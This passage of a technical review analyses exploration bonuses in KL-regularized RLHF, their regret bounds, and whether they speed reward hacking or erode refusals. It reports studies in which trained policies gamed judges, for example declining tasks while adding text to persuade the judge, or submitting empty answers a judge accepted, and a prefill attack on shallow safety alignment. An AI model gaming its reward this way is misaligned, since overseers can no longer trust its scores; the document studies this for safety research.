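Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage condition, but their algorithm uses optimism. In each round, KL-UCB fits a reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and uses the best KL-regularized policy for the sum. Its total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order

(d/β) × log(NT),

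where d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times new data can surprise the learner. For rewards linear in a few features, it is close to the number of features. Ordinary bandit bounds grow like √T, so a logarithm is a large improvement.

The proof needs the bonus. With high probability, the bonus makes the estimated reward at least as high as the true reward for every response. The relevant squared error is then at least as large under the policy the learner runs as under the other intermediate policies, and the learner's policy generates the responses that receive feedback.

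The theorem assumes numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The paper calls the extension to preferences straightforward and proves a similar logarithmic bound for decisions made over several steps. Computing the bonus for a language model would be difficult, as with other confidence-bound methods.

### Greedy sampling and its constants

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also drops the exploration bonus. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference model, fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and adopts the best policy for that reward. This is XPO with the bonus set to zero, except that it fits a reward instead of a policy.

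The proof again relies on the KL penalty rather than optimism. The penalty limits how far any candidate policy can move from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two candidates assign to any response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so data from one always cover the other to some extent.

Under Bradley-Terry, the total shortfall is at most

(4/β) × exp(2/β + 1) × d × log(NT/δ),

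where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The offline version needs (6/β) × exp(2/β + 1) × C × log(N/δ)/ε comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of the reference model's responses. For general preferences, which need no hidden reward, the online constant grows like exp(9/β).

| β | Constant under Bradley-Terry | Constant for general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 130,000 |
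| 0.5 | 1,200 | 8.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 53 billion | 2 × 10⁴³ |

One constant in the Bradley-Terry proof is missing a square, and correcting it makes those figures about five times larger. At β = 0.1, the bound is useless until the learner has collected tens of billions of comparisons. The word "efficient" in the title refers to how the bound grows with T when β is fixed.

The paper leaves open whether these extra factors are necessary, but the two-response example from Xie and colleagues shows that some exponential dependence is necessary. While the greedy policy equals the reference model, both responses come from the reference model, as in online DPO. If ties again favor the reference model, the learner can miss the rare response for as long as online DPO can. The exponent for that delay is 1/(8β), much smaller than the guarantee's 2/β, so greedy sampling may do much better than its guarantee.

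The simulations don't settle whether deliberate exploration is needed. With six possible actions and β = 1, greedy sampling converged about as fast as the optimistic methods but had a slightly higher total shortfall. The lowest β in further runs was 1/3, and a penalty this strong still keeps every candidate policy close to the reference model, so an exploration bonus can add little.

### Preferences without a hidden reward

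Fast rates don't require a hidden reward, or even a KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a vector φ of d features and assume

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂), with Θᵀ = −Θ.

The condition on Θ makes every response tie with itself and lets the model represent preference cycles. With two features, for example, three responses can have feature vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each beats the next 70% of the time.

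The goal is a policy that does well against its strongest opponent, where both sides pay a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let X be how far the learned policy's penalized score against that opponent falls below ½. Let e be the error in the estimated preferences, and D the difference between the two policies' probabilities. A policy always ties with itself, so estimation errors matter only to the extent that the opponent differs from it. Up to constants, this gives

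X ≲ eD + e².

An opponent that differs a lot also incurs a larger penalty, and by strong convexity, D² ≲ X/β. Combining the two inequalities gives X ≲ e√(X/β) + e², so X is at most of order e²/β when β ≤ 1. The bound again scales with the squared error, and deriving it requires no formula specific to KL.

The result covers any penalty that is strongly convex in the policy's probabilities, including KL and chi-squared. (This is a weaker requirement than the strongly convex f discussed earlier, which excluded KL.)

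Lee and colleagues also replace the exponential in 1/β with a coverage assumption. The learner must have an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction, and C_min measures the variation in the weakest direction. The learner plays its greedy policy, while the exploration policy supplies the other response in each pair. The total shortfall is at most of order

min{ d⁴ (log T)²/(β C_min), d² √(T/C_min) },

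leaving out logarithmic factors in the second term. As β goes to zero, the second term takes over and the bound remains finite.

This method explores deliberately through its choice of responses, although its loss has no bonus. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could get similar variety by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. Experiments would be needed to determine whether such samples cover the relevant features. Also, because C_min is at most 1/d, the first term grows at least as fast as d⁵, which is 35 trillion for 512 features.

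### Reconciling the results with the lower bound

Xie and colleagues state their lower bound for β below about 0.087, and the good response in their example gets rarer as β shrinks. The table compares the assumptions, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Coverage assumption | Dependence on β | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, lower bound | Good response is exponentially rare | exp(1/(8β)) rounds | Regularized |
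| Two-stage sampling | Reference model has a small D² | D²/β² + 1/(βε) labels | Regularized |
| Greedy sampling | None online | exp(2/β)/β | Regularized |
| Greedy sampling with an exploration policy | Large enough C_min | 1/β, or none at a √T rate | Regularized |
| KL-UCB, with a bonus | None | 1/β | Regularized |
| XPO, with a bonus | Small coverability coefficient | No exponential | Regularized, or raw reward if β shrinks |

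In Xie and colleagues' example, the guarantee for two-stage sampling still depends exponentially on 1/β, through D². If the rare response has probability p, then D² is about 1/(4p), which is 130 at β = 0.02 and 67,000 at β = 0.01. The first stage has to draw enough pairs to find the rare response by chance. The guarantee is useful when p is moderate, but in that case online DPO would also find the response fairly soon.

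The choice of target matters as much as coverage. Suppose the developer cares about raw reward, and the best response has probability p under the reference model. The KL penalty can then lower the reward by up to β log(1/p), so keeping this loss below ε may require β to be as small as ε/log(1/p). With that β, the fast rate 1/(βε) becomes log(1/p)/ε², which is the ordinary slow rate. For greedy sampling, the factor exp(2/β) becomes p^(−2/ε), which is 10⁶⁰ when p = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.1. The fast rates therefore offer little benefit to a developer who uses the penalty only as a safeguard.

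In practice, passive sampling seems to provide much of the benefit of online training. Song and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and others in which online methods repeatedly outperformed offline ones. Tang and others attributed the difference to sampling from the current policy. Xie and colleagues regard this as separate from exploration, since their lower bound applies even to methods that sample from the current policy.

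Their own Llama 3 test suggests the relative size of the two effects. Iterative DPO without a bonus achieved about nine tenths of XPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. The test had no offline run, so part of that gain may come from DPO itself rather than fresh sampling. It also used general chat prompts. A fine-tuned model probably gives acceptable answers to such prompts often, but not to the hard mathematics problems on which Li and colleagues' bonus produced its largest gains.

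## Do exploration bonuses make reward hacking more or less likely?

An exploration bonus should reduce reward hacking when the learned reward is wrong for lack of data, because the model tries the overrated responses and new labels correct the error. When the labeler is wrong, the bonus should make hacking start sooner, because new labels repeat the error. How far the model then exploits the error depends mainly on β. The evidence is indirect, because the hacking experiments described below used no exploration bonus, and the XPO and GEB papers, which together tested four bonuses, didn't measure hacking directly.

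### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

Let r be the true reward, r_L the reward that the labeler's choices reflect, and r̂ the reward fitted to those choices. The total error has two parts:

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r_L) + (r_L − r).

The first bracket is the reward-model error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, at least for responses that the data cover. The second is the labeler error, which stays the same no matter how many labels the same labeler supplies. The guarantees for XPO and the other bonus methods assume r_L is the true reward, so they don't bound labeler error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise separates estimating a reward from optimizing it, and warns that a reward model that fits the recorded preferences well can still be a poor target for optimization.

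Xie and colleagues expect an optimistic choice to bring either a high reward or useful information, as in the bandit example. A flawed labeler makes a third outcome possible, in which the labels support the optimistic view even though it is wrong.

This matters most for an optimistic learner, because the bonus deliberately overestimates uncertain rewards, as Chen and colleagues explain, and the learner depends on the next labels to correct the overestimates.

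### A rare response that fools the labeler

Consider a prompt with two possible responses. The good one has a true reward of 0.5, and the labeler values it correctly. The bad one has a true reward of 0, but the labeler treats it as if its reward were 1. The reference model gives the bad response once in a thousand times. Under the KL-regularized optimum for the labeler's reward,

odds of the bad response = (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.5/β).

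| β | Probability of the bad response | Average reward according to the labeler | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The bad response becomes more likely than the good one once β falls below 0.072. In general, if the labeler prefers a flawed response by a margin g and the reference model gives that response with probability p, the flawed response becomes the more likely one when β drops below about g/log(1/p). Rarity is weak protection because this threshold depends on p only through its logarithm. Here, making the bad response a thousand times rarer only halves the threshold, to 0.036.

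None of this happens until the learner samples the bad response. Passive sampling, which draws two responses per round from the reference model, takes about 500 rounds on average to do so. XPO is much faster if it chooses, as in the earlier example, between the reference model and the best policy for the labeler's reward. After the first uninformative pair, the bonus breaks the tie in favor of the second policy. XPO then compares the two responses almost immediately at β = 0.05 and after about eight more rounds at β = 0.1.

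The labeler prefers the bad response in 62% of these comparisons. On average, each comparison lowers the exploiting policy's DPO loss by 0.03 relative to the reference model, so the learner keeps that policy. If the labeler judged the bad response correctly and only the optimistic reward were wrong, the good response would win 62% of the time, and each comparison would raise the exploiting policy's loss by 0.09. With a weak bonus, a few dozen labels would then be enough to make the learner drop the policy.

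Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO uses the same two reward values, 1/2 for a common response and 1 for a rare one. The only difference is that their rare response deserves its reward. Passive exploration takes a long time to find the rare response in both examples. This counts against it in theirs, but here the delay helps protect against reward hacking. Because the labels are identical in the two examples, no method that learns from labels alone can find the rare good response quickly and the rare flaw slowly.

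A strong guarantee can require reward hacking. At β = 0.05, the reference model's penalized score under the labeler's reward is about 0.16 below the best possible. Any method that reduces this gap to less than 0.1 must give the bad response at least 20% of the time.

A KL penalty of fixed strength helps protect against labeler error because it doesn't weaken as labels accumulate, and neither does the error. A pessimism penalty based on statistical uncertainty vanishes after enough comparisons, even if the labeler is flawed. Shrinking the KL coefficient β as the data grow, as recommended in theory for reaching the highest true reward, also removes the protection.

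Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing β. If the trained model becomes the new reference model after each iteration, as in SELM, two full iterations at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one at β = 0.05. The probability of the bad response rises from 13% after the first iteration to 96% after the second.

The mixed chi-squared penalty from χPO would keep the bad response's probability at about 0.9% even at β = 0.05, but it would equally limit a rare response that deserved its score.

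How much a bonus speeds up the discovery of flawed responses depends on the batch size. Xie and colleagues' Llama 3 experiment used about 20,000 prompts per iteration, with two responses to each. If one in a thousand of the reference model's responses were flawed, about 40 flawed responses would appear before the first update, with or without a bonus. The bonus matters for flaws rarer than about one in tens of thousands of responses.

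Some flaws in a labeler can be exploited on every prompt, as when a judge always rewards a certain phrase. A model that finds the phrase on one prompt can use it on all the others, but it may have to find the right answer to each hard problem separately. So passive sampling is probably better at finding general flaws in a labeler than at finding difficult answers.

### When the labels are right

The classic experiments on overoptimization contain no labeler error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold model that labeled every pair also defined true quality. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold reward followed

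- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a measures the early gain and b measures how quickly optimization reverses it. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) in the first case and at d = exp(a/b − 1) in the second. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

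In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It determined how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO follows a similar curve without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them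 about as well.

Their results on length show why a small KL divergence isn't always reassuring. A response's length explained more of its implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features. Correcting for length in the loss didn't prevent overoptimization. Longer answers are also common under any reference model, so a model can discover that a labeler likes them without an exploration bonus.

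These were offline experiments, so no new labels could correct the reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of adding new labels. Over four iterations, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them, and a much smaller proxy reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the proxy with a very weak KL penalty.

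In the first iteration, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth iteration, it stayed positive, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold model's. Keeping the comparisons from all iterations worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three iterations, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design tested.

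This is good evidence that new labels correct reward-model error, as the theory of optimism assumes. But Wolf and colleagues used no bonus, so ordinary sampling was enough to find most of these errors. With a bonus, they might have found the same errors with fewer labels, or found some of the errors that remained.

Starting each iteration from the supervised fine-tuned model was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous iteration couldn't recover once they had badly overoptimized, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the responses. A bonus that preserved variety might help a policy recover, but one that steered it toward overrated responses early could cause lasting damage. Ensembles, the remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023),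 also target reward-model error, but members trained on one labeler's choices will share that labeler's flaws.

### When the judge is wrong

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that contains both kinds of error. The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the labeler, and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. These judges then supplied the reward for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

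Policies trained with the immediate judges showed ordinary overoptimization. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. In principle, a strong enough penalty must prevent the collapse, but only by keeping the policy close to where it started.

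Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b too. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it consistently declined the task and added text designed to convince the judge that declining was correct. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this pattern, but it still gave the responses high scores.

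So the better judges removed much of the reward-model error, and the policy then exploited the labeler's error. More labels from gpt-oss-120b would only have reinforced the trick. An exploration bonus that works as intended could do the same, because it is meant to make the learned reward match the labeler's preferences on unfamiliar responses.

Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict how the policies trained with them would fail, since agreement on typical responses is weak evidence of agreement on the unusual ones that optimization finds. One immediate judge with 14 billion parameters, which also received scoring guidelines, agreed with gpt-oss-120b better than a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did (89.7 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for the policy trained with the first judge, while the policy trained with the second learned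 to fool gpt-oss-120b.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. A high score from a second language model is therefore weak evidence against reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues' policies found all this by passive sampling. With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, presumably once the policies had found the trick. An exploration bonus might have shortened the slow phase, but nobody has tested this.

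Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the best basis for predicting the effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct but had no influence on training. Some judges accepted answers with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim to be correct. For 14 kinds of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated the expected number of rewarded responses per training step, which they call exposure:

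exposure = 256 × (share of responses of this kind) × (share of these that the judge accepts).

The original model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without special preparation showed no hacking within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each kind to between 0.3% and 4% of the examples in a short round of fine-tuning. Hacking then occurred in 12 of 33 runs. The model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, but the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6. The number of steps before hacking began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

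A bonus can change how often the model gives an empty answer, but not how often the judge accepts one. If it made the answer with the highest exposure ten times as common, hacking should begin about ten times sooner. The models collected at least 234 rewarded responses of one kind before hacking began. At the rate the original model gives empty answers, collecting that many would take more than 8,000 steps even if the judge accepted every one. A hundredfold increase in that rate would bring this within a 300-step run.

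That calculation probably overstates the danger, because a bonus spreads probability over rare responses of every kind, not just empty answers. Most rare responses don't exploit the reward.

Another result from Lyu and colleagues suggests that exploration could reduce hacking. All the hacking occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a rewarded response counts for more when few others succeed. An accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. If an exploration bonus helps the model find real solutions, more of the other responses succeed and the empty answer has less influence.

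GEB's largest gains were also on hard mathematics problems. Li and colleagues checked those answers with an open-source program, so their result shows what a bonus can do when the labeler is fairly reliable. If they had instead used a judge like some of those in Lyu and colleagues' work, the bonus could have led to real solutions or to empty answers.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model kept producing another kind of empty answer, which later took over because the judge accepted it more often. In one run, the kind the judge preferred had already disappeared from the responses, so the first exploit remained. A bonus that maintains variety could therefore help a model move from exploiting a minor flaw in the judge to exploiting a worse one.

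Blocking a known flaw did little to delay reward hacking. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs and rejected the kind of answer that the model had exploited first, the model began exploiting another kind only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original runs.

### What the tests of exploration bonuses measured

In both the XPO and GEB experiments, a single model with about 8 billion parameters supplied all the labels, and other language models judged the chat benchmarks. Neither paper measured how far the labeler's scores drifted from true quality.

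The closest thing to such a check is GPT-4's coherence rating, which was about the same for DPO and GEB. A trick that produces fluent text, like the one Liu and colleagues found, could still get a good coherence rating.

GEB's small gains on a mathematics benchmark with definite answers suggest that hacking didn't dominate. The slightly longer responses from XPO and SE-POPO might reflect either a labeler's preference for length or more thorough answers. These trials ran for only three iterations, and hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment sometimes took hundreds of updates to appear, so its absence from a short trial would be only weak evidence against it.

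### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare online DPO with and without a bonus, using the same prompts, number of labels and values of β. Half the runs would use a labeler with a known flaw, and half would use the same labeler with the flaw corrected. A separate checker, not used in training, would measure true quality. As in Lyu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning could control how often the reference model gives the flawed response, for example once in a hundred, ten thousand or a million times.

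With the corrected labeler, the bonus should reduce the gap between the learned reward and true quality for a given number of labels. With the flawed labeler, it should make hacking start earlier, especially when the flawed response is very rare. If training runs long enough, the final amount of hacking should depend on β and hardly at all on the bonus. A higher final amount with the bonus would be evidence against this explanation, unless the runs without the bonus had not yet reached the flaw.

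The experiment should also look for tricks that nobody planted. One way is to follow *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which used GPT-4o to score batches of responses from 0 to 1 for strange text and for repetitive style. In that study, the smallest model began nearly every response with the same word, apparently because that opening earned a high reward whatever followed. People would still need to read a sample of responses, because a language model could miss a trick that also works on it.

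Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Lyu and colleagues' whole study, with 46 training runs, took about 242 GPU hours.

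## Can exploration bonuses push a model away from safe behavior?

An exploration bonus can push a model away from refusing harmful requests, because the bonus favors rare responses and safety training makes every response except refusal rare. In a simple example, the effect is large without labels, but a few labels favoring refusal remove it. No published safety evaluation seems to compare versions of the same model trained with and without a bonus, so the size of the effect in real models is unknown. Preference training can remove many refusals even without a bonus.

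### A model that refuses 99% of the time

The bonuses in VPO, SELM and XPO lower the log-probability of responses from a calibration policy, usually the reference model. On a harmful prompt, most of those responses are refusals. The bonus depends only on how common a response is, so it penalizes refusals that developers trained deliberately as much as any other equally common response.

Suppose a harmful prompt has two possible responses. The reference model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. There are no labels, the reference model is also the calibration policy, and the two rewards differ by at most 2. At β = 1, the attainable value is 0.042 if complying is better by 2 and 0.011 if refusing is better by 2. The optimist therefore adopts the best policy for the first reward, under which

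odds of complying = (0.01/0.99) × exp(2/β).

| Probability of complying | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Optimistic policy, no labels | 7% | 36% | nearly 100% |
| Optimistic policy, after a refusal wins one comparison | 0.14% | 0.02% | nearly 0% |

As in the student example, a single label can reverse the choice. One win for the refusal is enough if the bonus weight α is below about 65 at β = 1, 11 at β = 0.5, or 1.3 at β = 0.1. With a larger α, the refusal needs to lead by several wins. Labels are also noisy. A refusal that really is better by 2 still loses 12% of comparisons, so the first label may be wrong.

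Optimism also produces these labels sooner. About 1 in 50 pairs sampled from the reference model contains one refusal and one compliant answer, compared with about 1 in 8 pairs sampled from the optimistic policy at β = 1.

### How far the example carries over

Real models can refuse in many ways, so a bonus can make an unusual refusal more likely instead of compliance. Suppose the reference model refuses with one wording 90% of the time and another 9% of the time, and complies in the remaining 1%. If any two rewards can differ by up to 2, the optimistic method at β = 1 or 0.5 assigns a higher reward to everything except the common refusal. The policy then complies 4.5% of the time at β = 1 and 8.6% at β = 0.5, well below the 36% in the table. At β = 0.1, the attainable value is highest if only the rarer refusal has a high reward, so the policy almost never complies. The two-response example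 is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

In another respect the example is too mild, because the loss used for language models doesn't limit the reward gap to 2. The probability of refusing falls toward zero unless refusals win more than 0.99α comparisons on this prompt, so one win is enough if α is 1 or less.

The example also assumes an optimizer that compares complete policies. Under gradient descent, a log-probability bonus can't start the drift by itself, though the linear version of GEB can. If developers apply a bonus only to rejected responses, as in some of the experiments, its direction depends on which response the labeler prefers. When the labeler prefers the refusal, the bonus lowers the probability of complying.

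The effect of the bonus on safety also depends on which prompts are in the training data. In XPO, the bonus applies to reference responses that a labeler has compared with responses from the current policy. Any harmful prompt in the bonus therefore has a label, but if both responses were refusals, the label gives no information about complying. VPO's bonus is an average over the whole distribution of prompts, so it can cover harmful prompts that have no labels yet. If the training set contains no harmful prompts, the bonus can affect refusals only indirectly, through what the model learns on other prompts, and there would be no labels on harmful prompts to correct the change.

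### Reasons for less concern

Users won't necessarily see a harmful response that was sampled during training. Developers who use XPO keep only the policy that does best on validation data. This selection protects refusals if the data include harmful prompts and the labeler penalizes complying with them.

Online labels can directly steer a model toward safe behavior. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a guard model, Qwen3-Guard, supplies safety and refusal signals for the model's own responses. The KL penalty is switched off, so no term in the loss pulls the model back to its starting point. A labeler that rewards only helpfulness would push the model away from safe behavior, and more exploration would strengthen that effect.

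A model can refuse less often without becoming less safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa model that had learned refusals through supervised fine-tuning refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO on pairs that ranked a refusal above a compliant answer reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. When the reference model nearly always refuses a harmless prompt, an exploration bonus could help by encouraging the model being trained to produce an answer that the labeler can approve.

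The reference model may also be unsafe, in which case staying close to it preserves its faults. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts to use DPO failed to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt trained the model to prefer refusals over its own harmful answers. It learned to rank nearly all the training pairs correctly, with a margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1, but its freely generated responses didn't change.

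A model's behavior can stay the same despite a large DPO margin, because the margin reflects only relative changes. If the reported margin is the usual difference in implicit rewards, the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer rose by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A refusal that was initially a million times less likely than the harmful answer would still be 45 times less likely. Deliberate exploration could help in such a case. If we swap the two responses in the first example, the optimistic policy refuses 7% of the time at β = 1 and 36% at β = 0.5, before labelers have approved any refusals.

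### Why refusals are easy to lose

A small change at the start of a response can undo a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models on harmful answers to 330 instructions, and found that most of the KL divergence was in the first few tokens.

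The opening words of a response alone had a large effect on whether it was harmful. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot," the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained version normally gave no harmful answers, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when its response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 51.5% of the time with ten.

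So if a bonus makes a model slightly less likely to begin with a refusal, the rest of the response may well be harmful. This makes the choice between refusing and complying in the first example more realistic than it might seem.

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same kind of damage. After Qi and colleagues trained the safe Llama model to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a much stronger penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and summary quality hardly fell. A Gemma model's rate barely changed under either method, so the damage from harmless data varies a lot between models.

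But too little exploration may partly explain why safety training is shallow. Once a model almost always opens with a refusal, the reward has few chances during training to penalize what would follow a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues mention this link in a footnote without developing it. They addressed the problem by training on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 artificial examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This reduced the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%.

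An exploring model could supply some of the missing openings itself, and a labeler could reject them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that rejected harmful responses can have an effect well beyond the opening. Its staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into a response, provided they are read at special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training may therefore be able to use that distinction late in a response. Neither result comes from an exploration bonus, so it is still only a hypothesis that a bonus would extend safety training deeper into responses.

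### Distance from the starting model

Training a model on its own responses tends to keep it closer to the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and no KL penalty. Both methods could learn the new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

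To find out why, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own responses and two on responses from elsewhere, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. How far the model moved depended on the source of the responses. With responses from elsewhere, SimPO, a preference loss related to DPO, moved the model about as far as supervised fine-tuning did.

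Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a result about rewards that are either 0 or 1. Among all policies that always succeed, the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence gives failures zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the successes. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent.

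The KL divergence of that policy from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is the original success rate. It is 0.7 if half the responses succeed and 6.9 if one in a thousand does. The rare successes that exploration is meant to find therefore require a large move from the starting model on those prompts, whatever method finds them.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one, measured on the new task. A quadratic in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in language models. Pessimistic VPO keeps this divergence low when the reference model is the calibration policy, and the standard exploration bonus, which has the opposite sign, increases it.

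This is a good reason to suspect that bonuses increase forgetting, but it isn't a measurement. Published experiments often give the bonus a tiny weight, and Shenfeld and colleagues observed the relationship in training without a bonus. They measured forgetting in language models as lower scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, and didn't test refusals. They also left out online methods that reuse old samples, such as online DPO and XPO.

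### Measured changes in refusals

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured refusals directly. They trained copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, on different final batches of text. One batch was ordinary web text, while another contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. Each batch was about 1% as large as all the text before it. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate.

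Further training separated them. The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each copy lost, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts:

| Further training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on general chat preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |

Neither kind of training aimed to change refusals. The arithmetic task asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and its loss included a KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model. Both copies learned the task equally well, but their refusal rates fell by very different amounts. A developer therefore can't use good progress on a task, or how often the model refused before training, to infer that refusals are intact.

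The reinforcement learning runs lost less of their refusal behavior than the DPO runs, as *RL's Razor* would suggest. But the tasks and rewards also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own responses. The benefit of the safety text shrank to about half a point in a checkpoint that had seen 4 trillion tokens, and the protected copy refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were.

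The DPO runs used UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Mei and colleagues tested their bonus with Zephyr-7B. Any harm from a bonus would add to whatever effect plain DPO has on refusals with such data. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues include a refusal test in their main results. Xie and colleagues say the choice of β is important for safety and reliability, but they focus on small values.

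Results from larger models look more reassuring at first. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models after reinforcement learning on math or programming problems with checkable answers. The rate of harmful responses was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than before training. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data raised that rate by 24.8 points.

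The average obscures increases in models that started out safer. On the largest set of harmful prompts, the rate for a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning, while the rate for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model trained with supervised learning reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so reinforcement learning raised the rate much less. However, the supervised versions came from other groups and used different training data.

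Cho and colleagues also give a formula that helps to explain when refusals survive. For one prompt, let s(y) be 1 if a response is safe and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). The exact KL-regularized solution changes the probability of a safe response by

Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w].

They state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their derivation gives equality. If reward and safety are independent among the reference model's responses to a prompt, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Independence is plausible when the reward checks only an arithmetic answer and gives zero for everything else.

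An optimistic reward is much worse because it favors rare responses, and when a model refuses 99% of the time, most rare responses comply. In the first example at β = 1, the refusal rate falls by 5.9 percentage points under the formula, from 99% to about 93%.

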